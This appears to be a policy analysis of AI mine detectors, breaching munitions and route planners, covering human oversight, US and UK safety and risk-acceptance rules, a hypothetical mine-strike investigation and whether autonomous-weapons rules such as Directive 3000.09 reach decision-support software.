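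The decision to stop may have to come within seconds, and people under fire are unlikely to work out what a missed mine implies about the rest of the lane, so software could help. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the detector finds 95% of mined segments, as advertised, and a 10% chance that it finds only 40% on this ground. Ten per cent of segments are mined and the false-alarm rate is 10%, as before. If the first "clear" segment turns out to hold a mine, the probability that the detector is failing rises from 10% to about 56%. The chance of at least one more mine in the other 19 segments rises from about 17% to about 46%.

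An automatic warning would make sense at that point, but an automatic halt might not. The platoon could be under machine-gun fire with good cover 20 metres ahead. A halt that is safe for an empty robot vehicle could be fatal for thirty people in the open. The soldiers at the front also have to be free to stop on their own judgement, since they may see a tripwire before software detects it.

### Three reasons for insisting on a person

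The common accuracy argument for human review holds only if the reader catches mines that the AI misses. She can do this even if she is much less accurate than the AI. Suppose she finds only 60% of mined segments, but her errors are independent of the AI's. If the platoon uses only segments that both mark as clear, the chance of a mine in the lane falls from 11.6% to about 5.3%.

The argument that somebody must be accountable for a death works only if that person could have decided otherwise. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, examines air-defence systems that formally keep a human in or on the loop. Their operators may have nothing useful to do until they suddenly have to act, often with only a couple of seconds to decide, and they may not understand what the system is doing. On the French Crotale system, the operator has limited time to override the software's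 choice of sensor.

The platoon's engineer could be in the same position. If a lane appears on her screen with a five-second countdown and no images, her approval shows investigators who signed off but does almost nothing to protect the soldiers. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, describe a similar problem in AI targeting, where oversight can nominally satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement while incentives, automation bias and opaque systems undermine it. To hold the engineer responsible, her commander would have to give her time to look and some evidence besides the label, and accept delays without holding them against her.

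A third argument is based on fairness. Soldiers usually cannot refuse a lawful order because they think it is too dangerous, so the person giving the order owes them a judgement that the danger is justified. Soldiers and their families should be able to ask that person for reasons afterwards. A program can list the factors behind a route, but it cannot answer to the platoon or be held responsible if the route was a mistake. This argument would still apply if the software were as accurate as the best commander.

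Soldiers are owed a judgement about whether to send them, but this does not require a human to perform every step. A commander can make that judgement using an image that software has read. If having a human read the image makes the soldiers more likely to die, most of them would presumably prefer to do without it. Fairness is therefore a strong reason for the commander to decide whether to commit troops, but a much weaker reason for an engineer to reread every image.

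### The case against last-minute approval

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* that late human overrides are least reliable when the stakes are highest. He is writing about targeting. In his example, soldiers have a report linking a threat to a white van, but any van they see may be harmless. Santoro disputes the claim that only a human can read the context, such as the van's movements and timing. He argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a person, developers can in principle build them into a model.

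He also answers the objection that combat is too novel for a trained model. If a model trained on extensive data fails in a situation, he sees no reason to expect a stressed operator to do better. He wants doctrine and rules of engagement to set the balance between missed threats and false alarms before the system is used. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of second-guessing individual outputs. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a Dstl paper by Boardman and McNeish, similarly looks at human involvement over a system's whole life.

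In mine clearance, the engineer could do this kind of monitoring by sending robot vehicles through segments marked "clear" and counting the mines they find. With the invented detector, about 0.6 of every 100 such segments should hold a mine. If the vehicles find three in the first 100, she has good reason to suspend the detector, because one working as advertised would miss three or more only about one time in 40. She could notice this without being better than the AI at reading a single image.

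Santoro's case is strongest for reading images under fire. In Singh and Szajnfarber's simulations, the AI read roads much faster than a human and was more accurate on sand. An army that replaced the AI with a human on sand would make troops wait longer for less accurate readings.

Santoro's argument is weaker where the person has information that the system lacks, because he limits his claim to an operator who has no more information than the system and is under extreme time pressure. A platoon leader who can see freshly turned earth, or who has just heard that the mission is cancelled, does not fit that description. The novelty argument also assumes that the operator has to give an answer. On unfamiliar ground, she can send for another sensor or choose another road, while a detector built only to output "mined" or "clear" will still label the ground.

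Santoro would hold everyone in the chain responsible, but to different degrees. An engineer who built a system in good faith and followed procedure would bear a different responsibility from one who ignored known failures. Armed forces already distinguish mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, so this is a workable answer to the claim that only a last-minute approver can be accountable. This approach would require records of who chose the threshold and what evidence that person had, because otherwise each person in the chain could blame someone else.

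### Munitions in the breach and specialists at sea

*Successful Large-Scale Combat Operations Require Artificially Intelligent Breaching Munitions* (Carvelli, 2026) makes the military case for sending machines first. Carvelli, a US Army lieutenant colonel who has commanded an engineer battalion, proposes munitions that do not yet exist. A swarm of drones would fly over enemy ground, and AI would find and map the obstacles from the drones' data. The commander would then plan the breach, and small explosive robots would blast the lanes. Soldiers would validate and redirect the process from a distance.

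Carvelli's main reason is that the present equipment is scarce and puts its crews at risk. An armoured engineer company has two to four assault breacher vehicles, which are tank-based machines that open, check and mark lanes. Their readiness rates range from 50% to 70%. If breakdowns are independent, a company with two vehicles has a 9% to 25% chance that neither works. Lighter units must tow a mine-clearing line charge, a rocket-launched string of explosives, up to the minefield. Carvelli quotes General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, as saying "we've lost our mind" about the fact that soldiers still drive these charges forward.

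Garcia and Colley, whom Carvelli cites, suggested in an Army publication putting more emphasis on training soldiers to breach deep obstacles. Carvelli accepts that this could help but doubts it can solve the problem when the enemy watches the breach constantly and shells it heavily. Remote control of the existing vehicles would protect their crews, but he expects the enemy to destroy the vehicles anyway. A swarm of robots six inches tall would be harder to stop and could also create decoy breaches.

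The case for getting people out of the breach is persuasive, but the evidence for the AI is thin. Carvelli mainly cites 91.8% accuracy at recognising the PFM-1, a Russian anti-personnel mine, on constructed patches of sand, grass and rubble. He acknowledges that this was a peacetime test of a single mine type, and wants the Army to validate the models thoroughly before combat. He also warns about biased training photographs. If they showed people beside the mines, the AI might direct munitions only to mines with people near them.

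Under the proposal, the commander makes most of the value judgements because he plans the breach. It is less clear how people would supervise the swarm. If one soldier spent 10 seconds checking each of 200 munitions, the job would take about 33 minutes, and much of the promised speed would be lost. Approving whole batches would be faster but would make each check a formality. Carvelli suggests that people could move from in the loop to on the loop if developers succeed in making AI respect human ethical limits. A more immediate question for soldiers about to use the lane is whether the blasts have left any mines behind, and Carvelli doesn't explain how remote supervisors would find out.

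*Hybrid Mine Countermeasures*, a Naval Mine Warfare blog post on the Italian Navy, makes a more cautious case. It says that autonomous systems are becoming able to find objects and judge whether they resemble mines, but that confirming what the objects are and clearing them still depends heavily on supervised systems and specialist operators near the scene. The Italian Navy keeps crewed ships that can launch uncrewed systems when useful and do more detailed work themselves when necessary.

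This claim is about current technology, so it could become outdated. Seapower Magazine's *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM* (2026), a November press release, announces that the companies have demonstrated autonomous mine countermeasures from end to end. A successful demonstration by the manufacturers shows that they can link the stages together, but it is much weaker evidence that specialists are unnecessary when a seabed is cluttered or a mine is of an unknown type. Even a perfect demonstration would not settle who should tell a captain to sail through.

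### Where the line is disputed

Evidence can justify automating factual classification. If trials on similar ground show that adding a human reader finds few extra mines and takes a lot of time, an army has good reason to let the AI read alone. Trials cannot settle whether a mission is worth a 5% risk, because people who agree on every measurement may still disagree about that. Setting the acceptable risk and committing troops both require this kind of judgment, but most software mixes it with factual classification.

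*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that an objection to one type of military AI may not apply to another. For example, systems that process intelligence can take over analytical work without necessarily replacing human judgement on the gravest decisions, while systems that recommend targets may let people hand over to them the decision about who lives or dies.

A lane map fits both descriptions. It classifies images, as an intelligence system does, but a single green line across a minefield is also in effect a recommendation that thirty people walk there. Wood and colleagues point out that the two types of system can make the same mistakes, and that one is more serious only because of the significance of its output. By that standard, a label of "clear" belongs with the more serious outputs, even though the program doesn't fire a weapon. Showing estimated risks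 and alternative routes instead of one line would leave more of the decision to the commander, if he had time to read them.

People also disagree about when human judgement is needed. Suppose the company commander orders at nine in the evening that the platoon may cross once the estimated risk falls below 2%, and the software releases the lane at three in the morning. A person has set the acceptable risk and authorised the crossing, which is roughly what Santoro recommends for targeting. But nobody has checked at three whether the surrounded unit still needs help. If the commander wants the platoon to call him before anyone enters the lane, he also has to decide what they should do if the radio is jammed.

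## Who oversees the system, and who may accept the risk?

The engineer and the company commander are closest to the platoon's crossing, but other people also affect whether the lane is safe. Someone reads the doubtful images or blows up the mines, someone tracks the model's performance over weeks of use, and officials approved the system long before the platoon saw it. An army can fill all these posts and still have poor oversight if the people in them lack information, time, training or the power to refuse.

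### Five jobs and what they need

| Job | Information | Time | Training | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reader or disposal operator | Original images, and where the sensor saw poorly | Minutes per image or object | Practice on mines the AI missed | Leave a segment unlabelled or a charge unfired |
| Engineer who declares the lane clear | Miss rate on similar ground, and which checks took place | Enough to send for another sensor | The detector's known weaknesses | Withhold the lane without penalty |
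| Commander who commits troops | Estimated risk, its assumptions, other routes | Enough for a question by radio | What the estimate leaves out | Delay, reroute or refer the decision upwards |
| Person monitoring the model | Mines later found in "clear" ground, version in use, new terrain | Regular hours away from the fighting | Statistics and testing | Suspend the model |
| Officials who approve the system | Test results by terrain and mine type, and what nobody tested | Weeks | Safety engineering and AI testing | Reject the system or restrict its use |

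These requirements are inferred from the experiments on human checking, not taken from any army's job descriptions. They apply whether the engineer approves each lane or only has a veto.

The image reader is usually short of time. At four minutes a segment, one person would need about 67 hours to read all 1,000 segments of the hypothetical field, so somebody has to decide which ones to skip and tell the engineer. A wrong label can endanger the disposal operator needlessly by sending him out to attach a charge to a rock. He needs permission to turn back if the object or its surroundings look wrong.

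The engineer may have the formal power to refuse, but she will soon withhold very few lanes if her superiors count every withheld lane as a failure. Similarly, if the person monitoring the model has to call a contractor in another time zone to suspend it, platoons will go on using it in the meantime.

British policy supports several of these requirements. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, calls for training on unusual cases in which users must fall back on other ways of working. It also requires units to monitor an AI system's performance in use and says that a relevant expert should check any output that supports risky decisions. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of service until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

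### How the US standard rates a danger

American defence programmes rate dangers with the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists an amendment of 27 September 2023 as the current version. According to slides from NDIA (2024), a US defence-industry association, a working group found 62 gaps in the standard, and the Air Force would prepare an 882F if reviewers recommended one. The Air Force does not appear to have published an 882F yet.

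The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage, and calls that event a mishap. The programme rates each hazard by how bad the mishap could be and how likely it is. In the 2012 text, "catastrophic" includes death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" includes permanent partial disability or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital. "Marginal" covers injuries that cost at least one working day, and "negligible" covers lesser ones. The two ratings together give a risk level:

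| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. A danger that could kill someone never rates as low, however unlikely it is. The programme can remove it from the table only by eliminating it, and training, warnings and protective equipment do not count as elimination. One death and thirty deaths fall in the same column of the table.

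Used alone, the hypothetical detector leaves a mine in about 11.6% of 20-segment lanes, so a unit that used it for 50 lanes would expect to leave mines in about six. Some of those mines would not explode, but the matrix rates even an "occasional" death as a high risk. That rating is a fair warning, but it does not show whether the detector helps. Without the detector, about 88% of lanes would contain a mine, and the matrix does not include that comparison.

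JSP 936 allows such a comparison, giving route planning as its example. If AI takes over planning that people did before, its developers may argue that the risk is no greater than it was. This seems a better way to judge a tool that soldiers will use in a place that is already dangerous. But the result depends on what the AI replaces. Using the detector is far safer than crossing blindly, but a unit that replaced two independent readers with it would be worse off.

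### How software control sets the checking

The Department of Defense does not rely on this matrix alone for software. It reasons that most software is specific to its application, so it cannot estimate a software function's failure rate from past failures as it can for hardware. A mine detector is a partial exception because testers can measure its miss rate, but that rate may not hold on ground where the detector has not been tested.

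MIL-STD-882E therefore adds a rating of how much control the software has. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this rating as unique to the standard.

| Control category | What the software does | Minimum checking if an error could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nobody can safely step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
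| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment with time for independent intervention, or displays information that calls for an immediate, predetermined response | Same as for autonomous |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Same, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
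| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls anything hazardous nor gives safety information | None |

Less severe risks also require less checking. For semi-autonomous software, the programme can skip the code analysis if the worst outcome is critical, and both the code and design analyses if it is marginal. If the worst outcome is negligible, the programme only has to do safety-specific testing.

Suppose the drone's detector marks suspected mines in red along a lane, a radar cart then searches the lane, and a robot vehicle drives down it before any soldier does. The detector informs a critical decision and has two independent safeguards behind it, so it probably belongs in category 3. If the unit leaves the radar and the robot behind, the platoon relies on walking around the red marks. A missing mark then fails to prevent a mine strike, so category 2 fits better. The developers must now analyse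 the code as well, even though the software is identical.

The fit is imperfect, because category 2 describes an operator who responds to what the screen shows, and a missed mine does not appear there. A programme manager short of money might prefer to classify the detector as "influential", arguing that it only advises. The standard's definitions count against this, because they reserve "safety-related" for marginal or negligible harm and call anything that could kill "safety-critical". But the table that sets the required checking has an entry for influential software with catastrophic consequences, which a determined manager could cite in support of that classification.

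An example in the standard's appendix rates a software defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions remain to prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is low with three, medium with two, serious with one and high with none. With the radar and the robot both in use, a defect in the detector would be a medium risk. Without the radar it would be serious, and without either it would be high.

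This method is weak because it counts checks without measuring how well they work. An engineer who reads the same images as the AI may count on the form as one independent human action, even if she misses most of the mines that the AI misses.

A route planner's category depends on who acts on the route. If it shows a commander three routes with estimated risks, and engineers and a robot vehicle search the chosen one, it resembles the detector in category 3. If it steers self-driving trucks carrying soldiers, it belongs in category 2 when a safety driver has time to stop them and in category 1 when nobody does. A planner that only chooses the more economical of two safe roads is influential at most, because a mistake would just waste fuel.

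Code analysis is also less useful for a trained detector than for ordinary software, because many of the detector's errors come from its training images and a review of the code would not reveal them. JSP 936 acknowledges that in machine learning, developers often cannot trace how what the system is supposed to do leads to the detailed behaviour of the software, so it is hard to show that they have met the requirements.

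Programmes can skip the required checking, but they must acknowledge that they did. Unchecked software in category 1 or 2 counts as a high risk if an error could kill, and the programme manager must either fund the checks or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk. A 2018 presentation to NDIA quotes a stricter rule from the Pentagon's software safety handbook. Analysts who have no evidence about a piece of software traditionally assume it will fail, setting its probability of failure to one. In the invented field, this would mean planning as if the detector found nothing.

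### Who may accept the risk in acquisition

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, specifies which official may accept each level of risk. The programme manager may accept low and medium risks. The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts serious risks. The component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official of a service such as the Army, or the equivalent official for the whole department accepts high risks. The official must accept the risk before people are exposed to the danger.

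Soldiers have an indirect voice in this process. A user representative takes part throughout the system's life and must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. This representative is a command or agency at the same level as the official who accepts the risk. During tests, it is the command responsible for the people exposed. This safeguard prevents the officials who want to field the system from accepting such a risk alone, but a headquarters may agree to the risk without ever speaking to the engineer who later works with the system.

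According to a 2012 presentation to NDIA, each risk acceptance is valid only for a particular version of the system and particular operating conditions. This is awkward for AI that changes quickly. Domino Data Lab says it can retrain the Navy's mine-recognition models in six days, and the C5ISR Center changes its prototype the same day sergeants comment on it. Requiring the Navy's top acquisition official to sign for every new version would remove most of that speed, but if no new version needed a signature, crews would be relying on a decision about an older model.

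A reasonable compromise would be for the official to accept in advance any update that passes a fixed set of tests, and to review only updates that fail or that units want to use on new kinds of ground. JSP 936 already requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, partly because training a model on a new task can make it worse at earlier ones. For example, a model retrained to find Iranian mines might get worse at finding Russian ones.

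### Who may accept the risk in operations

After a detector is approved for use, someone still has to decide whether thirty soldiers should follow it across a particular field. US Army risk-management doctrine leaves that decision to commanders, who identify the dangers of a mission, put controls in place and judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The greater that risk, the more senior the commander who has to accept it.

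The company commander may know nothing about the detector's architecture, but he knows that a unit is surrounded on the far side. The acquisition executive knows the test results but not the mission. To make a sound decision, the executive needs a realistic account of how units will use the detector, and the commander needs to know the conditions under which the executive approved it.

The Army's operational scale rates risk as low, medium, high or extremely high. On the acquisition scale, "high" is the top rating and "serious" is the next one down. A commander told that a detector carries a "high" risk could therefore mistake the worst rating for the second-worst. A percentage given with its assumptions would be harder to misread.

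### The British directive

JSP 936 covers object-detection software for surveillance and AI in decision-support tools, so it would apply to both a mine detector and a route planner. Each use of AI receives one of five ratings for ethical risk, which includes physical harm. Major organisations within the ministry can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to defence-wide bodies, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. The ordinary safety rules still apply, so a moderate ethical rating does not replace a safety case.

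The rating measures the risk with controls in place and "working as intended", which is a generous assumption for human oversight. In the invented lane, the chance of a remaining mine is 0.7% if the engineer's errors are independent of the AI's, but 6.6% if the engineer misses half the mines that the AI misses. A project that used the first figure could be approved by someone less senior than its real danger warrants. Officials could avoid this by asking for a trial of the engineer and the AI together before they accept the human check as a control.

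Each major organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its AI projects have ethical assurance. Its executive board sends the second permanent under secretary an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence. When a system moves from development to operational use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. This requirement is a useful addition because test results can easily get lost at that point. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation has now appointed its officer.

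Appointing people is easier than judging particular models. The Ministry of Defence describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a discussion tool made with Dstl, the second part of the directive, which contains the risk-assessment toolkit, is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check how projects reach their ratings.

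### A strike in a lane marked clear

In a hypothetical incident, the platoon crosses beside the hedge at three in the morning, and the tenth soldier steps on a mine and dies. An investigator then reconstructs what each person knew.

The contractor's testers reported that the detector found 95% of mined segments on open grass but only 70% beside hedges. The programme office entered both figures in its hazard log, and the acquisition executive accepted a high risk on condition that units independently check any lane beside a hedge. The user representative agreed. The chance that a mine remains in a 20-segment hedge lane is about 52% without that check and about 4% with it, if the check finds 95% of mined segments.

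The condition went into an annex to the manual. The engineer's screen showed a lane marked "clear" with a risk of 0.7%, which the software had calculated from the open-grass results and an assumption that someone had made an independent check. She had five minutes and no second sensor, so she looked over the map and signed. The person monitoring the model had seen normal results, all from open ground. The company commander had decided to accept a risk of up to 5%. He saw 0.7% and her signature, and ordered the platoon to cross, though the soldiers knew only that the lane was marked clear.

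Nobody in this chain had accepted a 52% risk. The executive had accepted about 4%, with a check that did not happen, and the commander had accepted up to 5% and believed the risk was well below that. Nobody had told the engineer about the weakness in the model that her signature seems to accept, so she could not have weighed it, and her signature did not protect the platoon from it.

JSP 936 rejects, in principle, putting all the blame on the engineer whose name is on the lane, though that would be convenient for everyone else. It states that an AI system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator", and that developers and users must leave no accountability gap. Punishing her would also do nothing to add the hedge figure to the next engineer's screen.

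She might still bear some of the blame. If her training had covered hedges and she ignored it, or if the screen had shown that the 0.7% figure depended on a second check, she should have warned the commander. He could also have asked what the figure depended on. The investigator can judge this only with a record of what each of them had seen. Whether the dead soldier's family has a legal claim is a separate matter.

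### Records that would have closed the gap

The most useful record is a short sheet that accompanies each version of the model. It would give detection and false-alarm rates by terrain and mine type, list what nobody has tested, and state the conditions of approval and who set them. JSP 936 already requires models for real use to come with a record of their known errors and weaknesses, and requires operators and risk owners to learn what conditions the AI is meant for. It is slightly weaker on high-risk products made with AI, such as a lane map. It says the person who owns the risk of the decision "should" have the relevant information, and the directive uses "should" for recommendations, not orders.

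MIL-STD-882E requires a hazard log that records each danger, the measures against it, the evidence that they work and every acceptance of risk. The government and the contractor can both access the log, but an engineer working beside a minefield at night will not search it. She needs a one-line warning on her screen, such as "Beside hedges, finds 70% of mined segments. Independent check required."

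For each lane, the software could save the images, scores, threshold and model version, along with who reviewed them, for how long and with what other evidence, without taking any of the engineer's time. The commander would need only one sentence over the radio to give his limit, the estimate he saw and his reason for crossing. With these records, the investigator could tell a bad model from a rushed check or a deliberate risk.

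The monitor also needs a report whenever someone finds or sets off a mine in ground that the software had marked clear, whether or not it hurts anyone. Under MIL-STD-882E, if experience in the field shows a higher risk than the one officials accepted, someone with the proper authority has to accept the revised risk. After a serious accident, DoDI 5000.88 has the programme's lead engineer analyse the contributing hazards for investigators. A mine strike might not trigger either rule. The standard defines a mishap as unintentional harm, and since the enemy meant the mine to kill, a unit might record the death as a combat loss and never examine the detector. An army could prevent this by making the reports mandatory.

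A fair objection to showing a detector's weaknesses on every screen is that an enemy who captures the equipment will learn to lay mines beside hedges. JSP 936 allows developers to withhold details for security reasons if they find another way to give people sufficient understanding. The software could, for example, label hedge segments "not searched" unless someone enters the result of an independent check. The enemy might still work out why, but the platoon would no longer walk into those segments believing they were clear. MIL-STD-882E ranks design changes above warnings and training, and advises against relying on procedures and training alone when a mistake could kill.

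## Do rules for autonomous weapons reach decision support?

American rules for autonomous weapons do not apply to the platoon's lane map, because the map is not part of a weapon. They probably cover some machines that blow up mines, depending on whether a person or the machine picks the target. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons are similarly limited. Several researchers want to extend weapons rules to decision support, but they are thinking of strikes on the enemy. Some of the duties they propose would do little for thirty soldiers in a lane.

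### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue update

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update, due in early September, by early December.

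The update could change some of the answers below. Trump's order calls for the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". This wording is broad enough to include decision support but does not mention it. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks to American servicemembers of a rapid rewrite, including one that shortens testing. Congress may also intervene. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate's draft defense bill is more specific about autonomous weapons and military AI than the House version, which defers more to the Pentagon. The Senate's rules faced an uncertain path through Congress.

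Under the 2023 text, a weapon system that can select and engage targets on its own once activated counts as autonomous, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may search for possible targets, point them out and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

Both definitions begin with "a weapon system", a term that the directive leaves to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. Anything that is not a weapon system is outside the rules, however autonomous it is. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, cyber capabilities, mines and unexploded ordnance. All of these exclusions apply even when an error could kill the user.

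### Human judgement, testing and senior review

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the phrase has no formal or agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described it as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon. The requirement does not call for constant human control. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The revision did not add it to the directive.

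Developers must test both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch it off. The armed services must train operators in the weapon's limits, retest it after changes and watch for new conditions that call for more tests.

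Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before they enter use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended environment requires a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

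### Four systems under the directive

The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies these rules to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The answers below are therefore interpretations of the rules' text, not known rulings.

| System | Likely status | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Mine detector on an unarmed drone | Outside | No |
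| Mine detector on an armed vehicle | Doubtful, but probably outside unless it finds targets for the vehicle's weapon | No, if an operator selects the targets |
| Route planner | Outside | No |
| Underwater vehicle, operator picks the mine and fires the charge | Doubtful | No |
| Underwater vehicle, picks the mine and fires by itself | Autonomous weapon, if it counts as a weapon at all | Usually |
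| Breaching munition, commander picks each mine | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Breaching munition, picks its own aim point in an area | Inside, but doubtful whether semi-autonomous or autonomous | Only if autonomous |

The mine detector's red marks resemble one of the functions in the semi-autonomous definition, "cuing potential targets to operators". But the definition covers that function only in a weapon system, and the platoon's drone is unarmed. The exclusion for mines does not apply here, because it covers mines, not the equipment that searches for them.

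Whether the directive applies is less certain for a vehicle such as the Stryker on which the C5ISR Center mounted its threat-tagging software. If the vehicle carries a gun, the exclusion for unarmed platforms no longer applies. The software would probably still fall outside the directive if it only warned the squad about mines, but inside if it also pointed out targets to the gunner, even though it would miss mines at the same rate in both cases.

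A route planner is the clearest case. The exclusion for unarmed platforms applies "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous", so it would cover a driverless truck that carries thirty soldiers along a route it selects. A planner that directs armed vehicles selects their routes but not their targets.

The directive refers to "materiel targets", so an object such as a mine could be a target. It is less clear whether the underwater vehicle, a tool for destroying mines, is a weapon. A navy could argue that its explosive charge is disposal equipment. If an operator steers the vehicle through a cable and fires the charge, the navy could also compare it to a wire-guided munition, which the directive excludes. A stricter reader would call it a semi-autonomous weapon. The testing and training duties would then apply, but none of these classifications would lead to senior review.

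Suppose instead that the vehicle itself identifies an object as a mine and blows it up. If the vehicle is a weapon system, it is an autonomous one, and whether it needs senior review depends on the exemptions. One covers supervised systems that defend crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which hardly fits a mine that has lain on the seabed for weeks. Another covers supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, without that condition. Read literally, the exemptions might free the vehicle from senior review when it clears a channel for robot boats but not when it clears the same channel for a crewed destroyer. That would be sensible for the crew, though probably unplanned. Both exemptions require an operator who can step in, so a vehicle that dives out of contact would qualify for neither.

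The breaching munition fits most easily within the directive, which expressly covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection". The rocket-launched line charge that armies use now is probably outside it because it is unguided. The small explosive robots that Carvelli proposes would be covered if they chose their own aim points.

Whether these systems need senior review depends on what the commander has already selected. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but every tank of a certain model is not. By that distinction, forty mapped mines in one strip would probably count as a specific target group, while "any PFM-1 mine within 500 metres" probably would not.

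Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that breaks up before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A similar problem could arise if the enemy fires new mines into the strip after the commander has approved the map. If the munitions may attack those mines, they engage targets that nobody selected, but otherwise they leave the mines for soldiers to step on. Tighter human control of the targets could therefore make the lane more dangerous, unless someone has time to approve a new map.

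The Pentagon may soon have to decide this question. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Army guidance of 1 October 2026 includes breaching systems among the autonomous equipment the Army wants to field faster, by fiscal year 2028.

### Missed mines and "unintended engagements"

Even when the directive covers a system, its main safety aim is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. This includes a breaching munition exploding beside a friendly squad, but not a munition missing a mine that the squad then steps on, because American forces have used no force against the squad.

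The directive defines "failure" more broadly, to include any inability to perform as designed, whether from software errors, enemy decoys or faulty interaction between people and machines. But it requires the armed services to minimise failures only in the sense of reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level. That duty does not cover preventing missed mines, even though a missed mine counts as a failure.

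Tests of the munition's effectiveness should still reveal how many mines it leaves behind, but testers might report the missed mines as poor performance rather than as a danger to their own troops. An official who read only the part of the report on unintended engagements could then approve a munition that never hit the wrong target but often left mines in the lane.

### The UN talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. Decisions require consensus, so any one state can block them. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend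 whether the instrument should be legally binding.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries unsuccessfully proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to an immediate mandate to negotiate.

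Governments were still discussing draft text in 2025, including how to define autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that international forums use no agreed definition, so there is no settled wording to apply to the four systems. But the talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. A mine detector and a route planner do neither, so the new instrument will probably not cover them unless states deliberately widen its scope.

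The underwater vehicle and the breaching munition could fall under rules for autonomous weapons if they choose their own targets. That would depend largely on whether states count a mine as a target. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under this proposal, a machine that attacks mines would normally be restricted rather than prohibited, since mines are objects.

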